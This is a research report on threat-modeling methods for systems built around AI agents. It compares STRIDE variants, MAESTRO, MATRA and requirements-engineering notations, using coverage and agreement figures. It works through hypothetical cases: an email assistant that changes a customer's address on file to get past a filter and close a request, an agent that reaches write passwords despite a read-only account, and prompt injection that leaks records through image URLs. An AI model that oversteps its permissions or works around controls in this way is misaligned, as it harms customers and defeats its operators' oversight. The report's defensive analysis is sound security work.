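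Two different methods are called STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani published the first in 2021, for machine learning in general. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it extends the analysis to assets involved in collecting data, training a model and deploying it. For each kind of asset, the analyst considers how it could fail and which security property the failure would violate. Someone analysing the email assistant would therefore ask where the model's training data came from. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) notes that the analyst must do all this by hand and that Mauri and Damiani evaluated the method on one system, without users.

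*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a method of the same name that gives each STRIDE category a new meaning. The last column of the table lists threats to the email assistant that fit a category's original meaning but not its new one.

| Original category | New meaning | Threat that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model | A stranger uses a customer's forged address |
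| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | An employee alters customer records |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from | A customer denies having sent a request |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying a model | A thief copies a backup |
| Denial of service | Exhausting the model's computing resources | One very broad query ties up the database |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing a model's safety training | None on the experts' list |

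The last row is an improvement because it points the analyst towards prompt injection. But about six of the ten threats on the experts' list for the email assistant no longer fit any category, so an analyst would also need the categories' original meanings. ASTRIDE avoids this problem by keeping the six categories and adding a seventh.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a test chatbot that read customer emails. They identified the emails as a route for prompt injection, then made 150 attack attempts with 50 different prompts. About 80% succeeded at first and 15% after the researchers added countermeasures. These results confirm that the threat was real and that the countermeasures helped, but they provide little evidence about the method's recall, because the researchers had no reference list of threats and did not compare the method with ordinary STRIDE.

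### STRIDE against a catalogue built with MAESTRO

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's set of rules for AI agents that buy things on a user's behalf. A purchase requires a signed digital approval called a mandate, which other parties check before they release money. The signature protects the mandate against later changes but does not protect the information the agent used to write it.

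In one of the attacks they demonstrated, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The agent has a component that should warn the user if a mandate exceeds this limit, but a software update has made it too lenient. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the checkout may require up to $80. The agent writes the higher limit into the mandate, and the user sees no warning and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

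Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a written description. One run per deployment with GPT-5.3 produced 124 threats in total. A second model, GPT-5.5, compared every threat in the catalogue with all 124. A match counted as partial if it covered the main failure and its effect but missed some detail specific to the protocol.

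| Family of threats | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation: the mandate differs from what the user wanted | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Authority spoofing: an approval appears to come from the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| Supply chain and trust roots: the system trusts illegitimate software or servers | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 69% |
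| State binding: an approval becomes separated from the conditions it was meant for | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 67% |
| Accountability: records do not show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 43% |
| All | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 | 67% |

STRIDE-GPT did best on authority spoofing, which is close to one of STRIDE's categories. It did worst on accountability, although this is close to another STRIDE category, repudiation. The families are small, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Counting only full matches lowers the overall figure from 67% to 40%. Since the catalogue describes one system, these figures are close to recall.

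The researchers checked all 32 matches and changed one from full to partial. They did not check whether GPT-5.5 had missed matches for the other 16 threats, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher than 67%. Two outside specialists examined those 16, but only to decide whether each was a valid threat and different from the matched ones. They disagreed about one at first but eventually accepted all 16.

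All 124 threats that STRIDE-GPT identified matched something in the catalogue, so the tool added nothing new. This is some evidence that the catalogue is broad, but the two analyses were not fully independent. STRIDE-GPT worked from the same description of the protocol's life cycle and security properties, which Aviv and colleagues acknowledge may have increased the overlap.

The comparison also favours MAESTRO. Aviv and colleagues used it to build the reference list, so its coverage would be 100% by definition. They could also study the protocol in depth and revise their list, while STRIDE-GPT had one attempt per deployment. The 16 missing threats may reflect this difference in effort more than any difference between the methods. A fairer test would give both methods to the same model, or to similar teams, and score them against a list derived from neither. Aviv and colleagues left out the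 official MAESTRO tool because it would not have been independent of their list. They also considered ASTRIDE but found no public version that they could run.

They did demonstrate attacks for all eight threats they rated high risk, so at least those eight are possible on their test system. They also built a scanner that checks code and running agents for threats in the catalogue. With all its checks switched on, the scanner found 14 of 18 threats across four test deployments. The four it missed all involved semantic manipulation. Because the scanner was built to look for these threats, the misses suggest that semantic manipulation is hard to detect even after someone has thought of it.

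### Three adapted methods on one email system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods to a small company's system, which is similar to the email assistant. It reads emails and attachments from customers and writes market reports for them, partly using language models. The system's diagram has 46 elements, but the researchers analyzed only four processes that involve AI and the data flows around them.

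The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI, a tool by von der Assen and colleagues, lets users draw a diagram with special symbols for AI assets such as prompts and training data, then looks up threats to those assets in public catalogues. The researchers compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, nine of which applied to the system.

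| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | yes | yes | yes |
| Data and model poisoning | yes | yes | yes |
| Unbounded consumption (overloading the model) | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | no | no | no |
| Improper output handling | no | no | no |
| Excessive agency | no | no | no |
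| System prompt leakage | no | no | no |
| Misinformation | no | no | no |
| Coverage | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

All three methods together would have covered no more of the list than ADMIn alone. Their shared omissions matter most for the question of whether an agent can be a source of threats, because all three missed excessive agency and misinformation, which can both cause harm when nobody is attacking the system.

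Prompt injection is missing from the first column partly because the researchers matched threats to OWASP's risks only when the correspondence was clear. The AI-as-a-Service framework does include evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates an input to change how a model behaves, and a more lenient scorer might have counted these as prompt injection.

The study did not apply ordinary STRIDE to the system, so the results do not show how much the adaptations improved coverage. The three methods tested were chosen from a literature search in June 2025 and did not include MAESTRO. The low coverage therefore applies to these three methods, not to every method now available.

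Seven of the company's developers, who had not used any of the methods themselves, read a report on the results and rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores, and one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". This suggests that developers can learn about unfamiliar threats from an adapted method, even if it misses more than half of a short public list.

### Two coverage figures that need care

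*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems with several agents. A language model helped generate the threats, and a specialist reviewed them. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, with 65.3% coverage.

The 65.3% that Nguyen and colleagues report for OWASP's guidance is probably an average score. It does not mean that the guidance covers about two-thirds of the threats, because they also report that no framework covers a majority of any of their nine categories, and a framework that covered 65% of all the threats would have to cover a majority of at least one. They rated each framework on a three-point scale, and 65.3% of 3 is 1.96, just below the 2 they set as the minimum expected average. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework that ignored every threat would still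 score 33%.

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) extends LINDDUN, a privacy method that works much like STRIDE, with 100 examples involving generative AI. Three analysts then worked together to apply the extended method to an assistant made up of several agents. Only 9 of the 98 threats they found came from the new AI-specific entries, so the existing method already described most of the threats. Those 9 could still be serious threats that the analysts would otherwise have missed, but the result suggests that replacing an established list with an AI-specific one would be a mistake.

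### Agreement on how severe a threat is

Aviv and colleagues also tested whether people rate the same threats the same way. One person had rated the threats in the catalogue, and eight participants from universities and industry then independently rated 25 of them. All eight rated five of the threats, and two groups of four each rated a different ten, for a total of 120 ratings. For each threat, participants answered 21 questions, such as what access an attacker needs and how much the agent acts on its own, and the researchers calculated a severity band from the answers.

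The result matched the original band in 111 of the 120 ratings (92.5%). Two participants who rated the same threat reached the same band 92.3% of the time. The researchers also calculated two coefficients that correct for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

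Both coefficients give less weight to a disagreement between neighbouring bands, such as medium and high, than to one between distant bands. They correct for chance agreement differently, and the difference matters most when nearly all the ratings fall into a few neighbouring bands.

Suppose every rating was either medium or high, and a quarter were high. On a four-band scale from low to critical, a disagreement between medium and high counts one-ninth as much as one between low and critical. If 7.7% of pairs disagree, weighted agreement is 1 − 0.077 ÷ 9 = 0.991. For this distribution of ratings, Gwet's formula gives a chance agreement of 0.361. AC2 is then (0.991 − 0.361) ÷ (1 − 0.361) = 0.99.

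Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the threats. Shuffled ratings would disagree in 37.5% of pairs, again only between medium and high. Both figures are divided by nine, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so alpha is 1 − 0.077 ÷ 0.375 = 0.79. These invented proportions give values close to both published coefficients, although the real distribution may have been different.

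Alpha is the more cautious measure here. A high AC2 shows that the participants' ratings rarely differed by much, which is easy to achieve when most threats belong in the same one or two bands. Alpha better reflects whether the participants could tell more severe threats from less severe ones, but its wide interval means that 25 threats were too few to determine this.

Neither coefficient measures agreement on finding threats, because the participants received written descriptions of the threats and the researchers had already chosen the deployment for each one. The teams at the two vehicle companies, who had to find the threats themselves, agreed far less.

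### Several people analysing the same system

No published experiment appears to have compared the threats that several people found when independently analysing the same system containing AI agents. Liao and colleagues had three analysts, who worked as a team. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz plan a study with several assessors because they recognise that differences in judgement could affect their risk scores.

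The closest experiment is von der Assen and colleagues' test of ThreatFinderAI on a platform for sharing medical data and training models on it. The platform had no AI agent. Four experts first built a threat model together and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and analysed the platform with ThreatFinderAI. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats.

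The successful participants were two data scientists, a software specialist and a pharmacist. This result is encouraging for beginners, but the task was easier than finding threats unaided. The tool's catalogue contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have had perfect recall and a precision of 46% (44 ÷ 96), if the experts' list was correct. The researchers say that participants still needed to discard less relevant threats, but they do not report how many irrelevant ones each person kept or how much the seven threat models overlapped.

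The four successful participants gave the tool an average usability score of 71 out of 100, compared with 50 from the other three. Some participants may have missed threats because they found the tool confusing, but seven participants are too few to establish this.

In a second test, at a legal advice company, an early choice narrowed the results. The company wanted a language model to draft objection letters using customer data and case files from another firm. The analysts chose the confidentiality of customer data as the main goal, partly because an adviser would check each letter. The tool then displayed only threats to confidentiality, and further filtering left three, all about data leaks. The analysts set the case files aside because their confidentiality was not critical to the company. But prompt injection can enter a system through outside text, so an analyst concerned with integrity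 would have had reason to examine those files first.

Even a single team can apply an adapted method inconsistently. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO to analyse an agent that monitors network traffic. They assigned each of ten threats to a main layer in two tables, first in an overview and then in a risk rating. The layers differ for four of the threats, including manipulation of the agent's memory, which is in layer 1 in one table and layer 3 in the other. As with the STRIDE categories at the vehicle companies, such differences could make two teams' agreement look lower than it was.

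Zambare and colleagues confirmed two of the threats by experiment. Flooding the agent with traffic increased the time between updates from 7 or 8 seconds to more than 13. Adding 20 false attack reports to the agent's memory file made the agent record far more traffic than necessary and slowed it down. They had given this second threat the lowest possible rating for how easy it is to exploit, but after the test they said the attack took little effort. Its overall risk score, 9, tied for the lowest of the ten, so a company that addressed the highest scores first would have left it among the last.

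People can also disagree when they classify attacks that others have already described. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of published attacks on AI agents, how well the people classifying the attacks agreed depended on the question. They had particular trouble agreeing on some decisions about evidence and safeguards.

### Whether the agent counts as an attacker

Aviv and colleagues write that the payment protocol's specification treats every role played by a language model agent as a potential attacker. Their own list of threat actors, which they define as individuals, groups or organisations, has four entries: the user, the merchant, the developer or operator, and an external attacker. They list the shopping agent and the merchant's agent separately as surfaces, the points where an actor can attack. If an agent behaves maliciously, they attribute this to whoever operates it or has compromised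 it.

This deliberate choice suits the camera example, where a merchant wanted more money, but it suits other threats in the catalogue less well. In one, the shopping agent fills in missing limits itself instead of asking the user, which produces a mandate that is too broad. In another, several agents each take an acceptable step, but the steps together exceed what the user wanted. Neither threat depends on a person with bad intentions, yet the catalogue's format requires an actor for every threat. An analyst who started from the four actors and asked what each might want to do could easily miss both.

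MAESTRO's threat lists also fall short of its aims. Huang criticises older methods for ignoring agents that secretly cooperate, or that cause harm by accident while competing for resources. Neither problem appears in the lists for MAESTRO's seven layers. The closest entry, among the threats that cross layers, is one agent's misaligned goals affecting other agents, but its example is an attacker poisoning the first agent's data. The lists also include agents that evade monitoring or bypass security controls, but describe them as designed to do so, which again implies a person behind the threat.

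*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines STRIDE with attack trees to analyse a healthcare assistant that can read patient records and use other tools. The roots of its three trees are interference in medical procedures, leaked records and loss of access. To interfere in medical procedures through prompt injection, an attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, for example with a stolen login, and then write text that the model will follow. The harder stage determines how exploitable the whole route is. The trees can be used to decide where to put defences, but they start from an attacker's goals, so they don't cover a model that gives dangerous medical advice without being attacked, which would cause the same harm.

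*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a related paper on the same assistant, makes one change that could help analysts look at the agent sooner. It sets out eight trust boundaries, including one for the software that directs the agent's steps and another for exchanges with the language model. If the email assistant had a similar boundary around it, its database query and the returned records would also cross a boundary, and students and professionals tended to concentrate on flows that do. The analyst would still have to consider that the assistant might send a harmful query without being told to.

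## Whether the notations can show a component with its own goals

Suppose the company tells its email assistant to close as many customer requests as it can, and lets it update customers' contact details. The filter from the earlier example still allows a record to go only to the address on file for that customer. A customer asks the assistant to send her account details to her accountant, but mistypes the accountant's address. The filter blocks the reply. The assistant then changes the customer's address on file to the mistyped one, resends the reply, which goes to a stranger, and closes the request.

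Nobody attacked the system, and the assistant used only the access it had. It acted as a goal-directed component, one that chooses actions to bring about an outcome and can try another approach when one is blocked. The company requested the outcome in this example, but a model could also learn an unintended goal in training. An analyst reviewing the design would have to anticipate such a chain of events, and the notation can make that easier or harder.

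### The assistant in a data flow diagram

In the original diagram the assistant is a process, so the analyst considers all six STRIDE categories for it. Each category describes something that happens to the assistant, such as someone altering its code or flooding it with email. The harm in the example falls on other elements. Changing the address is a kind of tampering with the database, and the misdirected reply is information disclosure. The analyst would consider tampering for the database and information disclosure for the reply, but might think of more familiar threats, as the experts did when they listed an employee altering records and someone reading an unencrypted reply. Because the assistant has permission to update addresses, a change it makes may not look like tampering.

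The analyst could reasonably draw the assistant as an external entity instead, since external entities are the parts outside the team's control and the company cannot fully control what a language model does. But the lookup table lists only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so this change removes four threat types from the analysis of the assistant. One of them is elevation of privilege, which covered prompt injection. An analyst who made the change out of distrust would get less help finding the best-known attack on the assistant.

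Splitting the assistant in two avoids this problem. The language model becomes an external entity, and the ordinary code that runs its queries and sends its replies becomes a process on the company's side of a trust boundary.

| Drawing of the assistant | Pairs for the assistant itself | Pairs in the whole diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 6 | 23 |
| External entity | 2 | 19 |
| Model as external entity, code as process | 2 + 6 | 31 |

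The total rises to 31 partly because the split diagram has six data flows instead of four. Elevation of privilege now applies to the code, which leads the analyst to consider whether the model could make the code do something it should not allow. The model's instructions also cross a trust boundary, which should draw the analyst's attention to them.

Repudiation also becomes more useful. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that the agent under evaluation may also be the component that has to report what happened, so its report cannot show that it left nothing out. The email assistant keeps no log of its queries, and an analyst who considers repudiation by the model would have a reason to ask for a log that the code writes.

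The analyst could still miss the changed address. It is a valid instruction from a component with permission to give it, so nobody has spoofed an identity or gained a privilege. The analyst would catch it only if, when checking the reply for information disclosure, they included records that the company's own system sends to the wrong person.

Some practitioners read the categories this way. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies STRIDE to an agent that books business travel. It lists threats in both directions, including the agent tampering with the internal data store, overloading it or denying having used it. The article concludes that in the simplest version of the system, where the agent only passes data between an employee and a database, replacing the agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats.

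The article recommends adding MAESTRO once the agent also deals with outside services, because the agent can then act as a process, data store, data flow and actor at the same time. In one MAESTRO example, which involves no attacker, an agent told to find the cheapest flight books the right day in the wrong year because later dates cost less. The example shows that an experienced analyst can record such a threat with existing methods, but the analyst had to realize that an agent might satisfy its instructions in a harmful way.

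### Threat sources in NIST's guide

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012, deals with threat sources separately from the system diagram. It divides them into four types.

| Type | What it covers | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computer systems | Capability, intent, targeting |
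| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, for example through ageing | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of infrastructure outside the organisation's control | Range of effects |

The email assistant fits none of these well. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government. Even if the analyst stretches this definition to include software, the lowest level on the scale for intent, which scores 0, describes an adversary that seeks to usurp, disrupt or deface the organisation's resources. An assistant trying to close a request is not trying to do any of these things.

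The assistant selected the address change as a way to deliver the reply, so it was not a slip like a typing error either. The structural type does include software, but only software that fails when conditions exceed what its designers expected, and the assistant was working normally.

The choice of type affects how the analyst estimates likelihood. NIST bases the estimate on capability, intent and targeting for adversaries, and on historical evidence and other data for the other types. Only adversaries do what the guide calls threat shifting, which means changing the timing, target, resources or method of an attack in response to a safeguard. The assistant looked for another way when the filter blocked its reply, so an analyst who classed it as an accident would probably overestimate how well the filter works.

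NIST offers the four types as a starting point that organisations should tailor, so a company could add a fifth for goal-directed components. It could rate these components by capability, access and how they respond when something blocks them, without deciding whether they are malicious. The guide also gives a reason to keep sources separate from events. An attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative error, a hardware fault or a power failure can all cause the same event, such as a server going offline.

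### MATRA and the OpenClaw case

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's approach to AI agents. It combines data flow diagrams with attack trees, and it goes further than most methods by requiring a non-adversarial threat source for any system whose agent can use tools without approval.

The analyst first draws the diagram and lists the assets, such as databases and passwords. Next, the analyst selects the relevant threat sources, and the system's owner rates how much harm each source would cause by compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. These ratings produce impact scenarios, each of which becomes the root of an attack tree. The root branches into objectives, all of which must succeed. Each objective branches into techniques, which the analyst looks up in public catalogues, and vectors, which are the specific places in this system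 where a technique could work.

In the last stage, the analyst rates the risk. For an attacker, the likelihood of a vector depends on whether the attacker is skilled enough to use it and whether existing controls would stop it. For an accident, skill doesn't apply, so the analyst estimates how likely the mistake is to happen on its own. Each objective gets the likelihood of its most likely vector, since an attacker will choose the easiest. The harm requires all the objectives, so the analyst uses the lowest of their likelihoods. Low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk is likelihood times impact.

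Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated this on a realistic but invented deployment of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. A developer who runs a small online booking platform uses it to query the platform's database and answer customers' emails. The researchers identified seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them high-impact. The four threat sources they kept were a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents.

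In one scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an email attachment to make the agent send out other customers' records. The risk is rated 9, the maximum. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access doesn't lower the rating, because the agent's message tool works outside the container. The agent could also put the data in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would load automatically. Restricting who can receive email and cleaning the agent's output together lower the rating to 3. The rating follows the easiest route, so a control doesn't lower it until the company has closed every comparable route.

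The scenario closest to a goal-directed component has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent writes a database command that omits the condition "unpaid". The command cancels every old booking, including paid ones, and the platform starts issuing refunds. This requires the agent to behave unexpectedly, which the researchers rate as moderately likely, and the command to change the data, which they rate as highly likely because the agent has full write access. The risk is the lower of the two likelihoods, moderate (2), multiplied by the impact, high (3), which gives 6. If the company gives the agent a read-only database account, the likelihood that the command changes the data drops to low (1), and the risk drops to 3.

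The score is 6 only because MATRA rates each scenario's impact at the highest level across threat sources. The owner rated the impact of corrupted database records as high when caused by an attacker but only moderate when caused by accident. Rated on its own, the accident would score 2 × 2 = 4.

### Rating the agent as an adversary

MATRA covers cases where an attacker manipulates the agent or the agent makes a mistake. Van hamme and colleagues do not rate an agent that corrupts the bookings in pursuit of its own goal, but their tables could be used to do so. The last three rows below are this report's illustration and assume that the agent is highly capable and that nothing prevents it from selecting a harmful action.

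| Source | Control | Agent selects a harmful change | Change reaches the data | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | None | Moderate | High | 6 |
| Accident | Read-only account | Moderate | Low | 3 |
| Agent as adversary | None | High | High | 9 |
| Agent as adversary | Read-only account, no other route | High | Moderate | 6 |
| Agent as adversary | Read-only account, another route open | High | High | 9 |

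The fourth row is 6 rather than 3 because MATRA's table never gives a fully capable adversary a low likelihood, however good the control. This is probably too pessimistic here, because a read-only account stops a capable agent as reliably as a careless one if the database enforces it correctly.

The last row is more worrying because the deployment seems to have another route. The agent's workspace contains a file with the passwords for the live database. The booking platform has to write to that database, so those passwords presumably allow writing. An agent that merely leaves out a condition would be unlikely to open the file and log in with a different account, but an agent looking for a way to complete its task might. The read-only account would then not protect the database until the developer removed the file or changed the passwords in it.

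An analyst using MATRA as written would probably never reach this table. The method keeps only threat sources with a credible motivation and a way to reach the system. The agent can reach the system, but nobody knows which unintended goals a particular model has, if any, so the analyst has no motive to write down. The analyst would therefore drop the agent as an adversary and keep it only as a possible source of accidents. This filter makes sense for human attackers, since it spares the owner of a small booking platform from planning for every foreign intelligence service.

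If analysts treat the agent only as a source of accidents, a more capable model would presumably get a lower rating, because it would leave out fewer conditions. But it would also be better at finding a second route when a control blocked the first.

Taking the highest likelihood within an objective also suits a single attempt better than repeated ones. If five independent routes to the data each work with probability 0.3, the highest likelihood is 0.3, but a component that tries them one after another until it succeeds has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83 of reaching the data. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderately likely paths interact, and recommend looking at the full set of paths as well as the easiest. They also acknowledge that the ratings depend on expert judgement. They report only one set of ratings, so the case does not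 show whether a second team would give the same ones.

### Notations in which attackers have goals

Researchers in requirements engineering, the study of how to specify what a system must do, drew attackers with goals two decades before MATRA. In the KAOS method, analysts break a system's goals into smaller goals and assign each to an agent, which can be a person, a device or a program. Van Lamsweerde's *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models* (2004) added attackers' goals, called anti-goals, to the method.

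The analyst starts from a security goal and negates it to get an anti-goal. For the email assistant, "only the customer receives the customer's records" becomes "someone else receives the customer's records". The analyst then asks who could benefit from this and why they would want it, which may reveal a broader goal and other ways of achieving it. Next, the analyst breaks the anti-goal down, as in an attack tree, until each branch ends in something the attacker can do or in a weakness of the system. Finally, the analyst describes what the attacker can observe and control, and which capabilities the attack requires.

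Van Lamsweerde's main example is an online bank. The negated goal is that an unauthorised person knows both an account number and its PIN. A thief who knows an account number can try one PIN after another, which banks usually prevent by limiting the number of attempts for each account. But a thief can also try one PIN on one account after another, and the usual limit doesn't stop this. The analysis produced this second route, which researchers had already found in a study of a real bank. A fixed list of threats tends to miss this kind of change of route.

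The method's question about who benefits does not fit the email assistant well. Van Lamsweerde defines attackers as malicious agents in the system's environment, but the assistant is part of the system and gains nothing from sending records to a stranger. An analyst who took the question literally would list thieves and competitors and leave out the assistant. But the company has written down one of the assistant's goals, "close the request." Asking how the assistant could achieve that goal leads to delivering the reply, then to getting past the filter, and then to changing the address on file. KAOS can represent each of these steps, but the analyst would have to apply the part of the method meant for attackers' goals to one of the company's own goals.

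Anti-goal modeling works only for goals the analyst knows, so it would not reveal what an assistant with an unintended goal might do. Van Lamsweerde also left open when to stop the cycle of finding threats and adding countermeasures. Attack trees have the same completeness problem. By 2004 he had tried anti-goals on only four cases.

In i*, another modelling language, analysts begin with the actors in a system and what they depend on each other for. *Security and Privacy Requirements Analysis within a Social Setting* (Liu, Yu and Mylopoulos, 2003) uses i* to identify possible attackers and their intentions, and to trace how one actor's failure would affect others. Van Lamsweerde objects that this approach finds only insiders, because it looks for attackers among the actors already in the model, and that it does not explicitly model the attackers' malicious goals.

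The ability of i* to find insiders is useful when analyzing an AI agent. The company depends on the assistant to answer emails, and customers depend on it to protect their details, so the analyst has to consider what would happen if the assistant failed either of them. Neither dependency requires the assistant to have a motive. Of the notations discussed here, i* leads the analyst most directly to the assistant as a possible source of harm, although the analysis still treats it as a suspected attacker.

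Misuse cases help less, because the misuser is a hostile actor outside the system. The customer could be a misuser, but the assistant is part of the system the customer misuses. To show the assistant as the misuser, the analyst would have to move it outside the system, much like redrawing a process as an external entity in a data flow diagram.

### The proposal to treat agents as insiders

Designers of controls for agents rarely consider that an agent might have harmful goals. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 systems that let users grant permissions to agents. Ten assume the agent is benign but fallible, six state no threat model, and the other five consider only threats from outside data or third-party tools. *SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, includes insiders among its adversaries, but describes them as developers and others with direct access to the agent's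 configuration or data.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, propose that the US government treat the AI models it uses for sensitive work as insiders. They wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. US definitions of insider risk require authorised access and actions that cause harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", but they don't require malice. But existing programmes for managing the risk mostly refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not cover AI models.

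This definition avoids the difficulty with NIST's types. The email assistant has authorised access, and its actions harmed a customer, so it qualifies whether it was following its instructions too eagerly, making a mistake or pursuing a goal from training. The analyst can list the assistant's permissions and consider what harm could follow from each. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* similarly lists deployed agents as internal threats alongside tools and users, and treats malicious objectives, hallucination and overoptimisation (pursuing a target too single-mindedly) as possible causes of the same behaviour.

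Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if a model evades the tests and monitoring. They base their concern largely on behaviour that researchers observed in controlled tests, and accept that models won't necessarily behave the same way in use. But their claim that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk people pose is too strong.

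*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents have broad access, like insiders, but can act on a large scale, like outsiders. Methods for managing insiders often assume a few trusted people whom an organisation can vet and watch closely. Some also depend on people making different mistakes. Requiring a second person to approve an action is a good safeguard, but a second agent is a weaker one, because agents trained on similar data may share blind spots.

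Gekker and colleagues drew up a ranked agenda from interviews and a workshop of 14 experts. Threat modeling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness. In the main description of this item, someone else directs the AI system, but according to a note, most of the work would also help if a model became an attacker on its own. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could benefit if organisations followed the agenda.

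*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against people's intentions because of what it learned in training. The survey describes every threat by the adversary's position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Two of these four fields are empty for the agentic insider threat, with position given as "none" and knowledge as "N/A". Its table of actors includes the developer, the user and other agents, but not the agent itself.

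Chu also argues that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because the definition covers only agents that behave correctly in tests. Some agents with unintended goals would presumably fail them. Threat modeling doesn't depend on detection anyway, just as a bank can plan for a dishonest employee without knowing who it might be.

### Whether distrusting the agent is enough

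Someone could accept all this and still see no need for a new method, because prompt injection already gives analysts a reason to assume that an agent may do anything its access allows. Securing a system against an assistant under a stranger's control also protects it against much of what an assistant with its own goals could do. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the best controls limit what an agent can do instead of trying to screen what it reads, and such limits work regardless of why the agent acts. On this view, the analyst should draw the model as untrusted, put ordinary code between it and everything valuable, and apply STRIDE as usual.

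This is a good argument, but it assumes that the analyst chooses those controls. A company worried only about prompt injection could reasonably scan incoming email for hidden instructions instead, or let the assistant read messages only from known customers. Neither control would have stopped the assistant from changing the address, because the customer's email was genuine and harmless. Unlike an attacker, a goal-directed component also already has access to the system, and it may do things an attacker would have little reason to do, such as sending a customer's records to a random stranger.

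The opposing view is that no fixed list of threats is adequate when an agent's goals are unknown and its routes change. NIST notes that knowing an adversary's intent and targets helps an organisation narrow down the threats it needs to consider. An analyst who doesn't know the agent's goals cannot narrow them down this way. In the OpenClaw case, rating the agent as a capable adversary with no controls in its way would give all eight high-impact scenarios a risk of 9, so the developer could no longer use the ratings to decide which to address first. Gekker and colleagues add that threat models may become obsolete as agents improve, and mention research in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities or disabled defences when they met obstacles.

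However, human attackers also change their routes, and analysts have never had a complete list of what people might try. Not knowing an agent's goals makes it harder to rank threats, but the analyst can still examine what the agent can reach. A more practical problem is that telling analysts to distrust the assistant may not be enough to make them examine it thoroughly. In conventional systems, students found fewer correct insider threats than outsider threats, and experienced teams dismissed many threats inside the trust boundary.

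### Putting the harm at the root

An analyst can avoid the question of motive by starting an attack tree from a harm and allowing for any cause. For the email assistant, part of such a tree could look like this:

- **A customer's records reach a stranger through the assistant (AND)**
  - The assistant tries to send them (OR)
    - The text of an email tells it to
    - It confuses two customers
    - Sending them helps it to close a request
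    - Any other reason
  - The records get past the filter (OR)
    - The filter fails
    - The address on file is wrong (OR)
      - An employee mistyped it
      - The assistant changed it

The first branch covers why the assistant acts, and the second covers how it succeeds. Blocking the second prevents the harm whatever the reason, so the analyst can list "any other reason" in the first without knowing what it might be. The company should stop the assistant from changing addresses by itself, for example by having an employee confirm each change. That control works equally well against prompt injection, confusion and an unintended goal.

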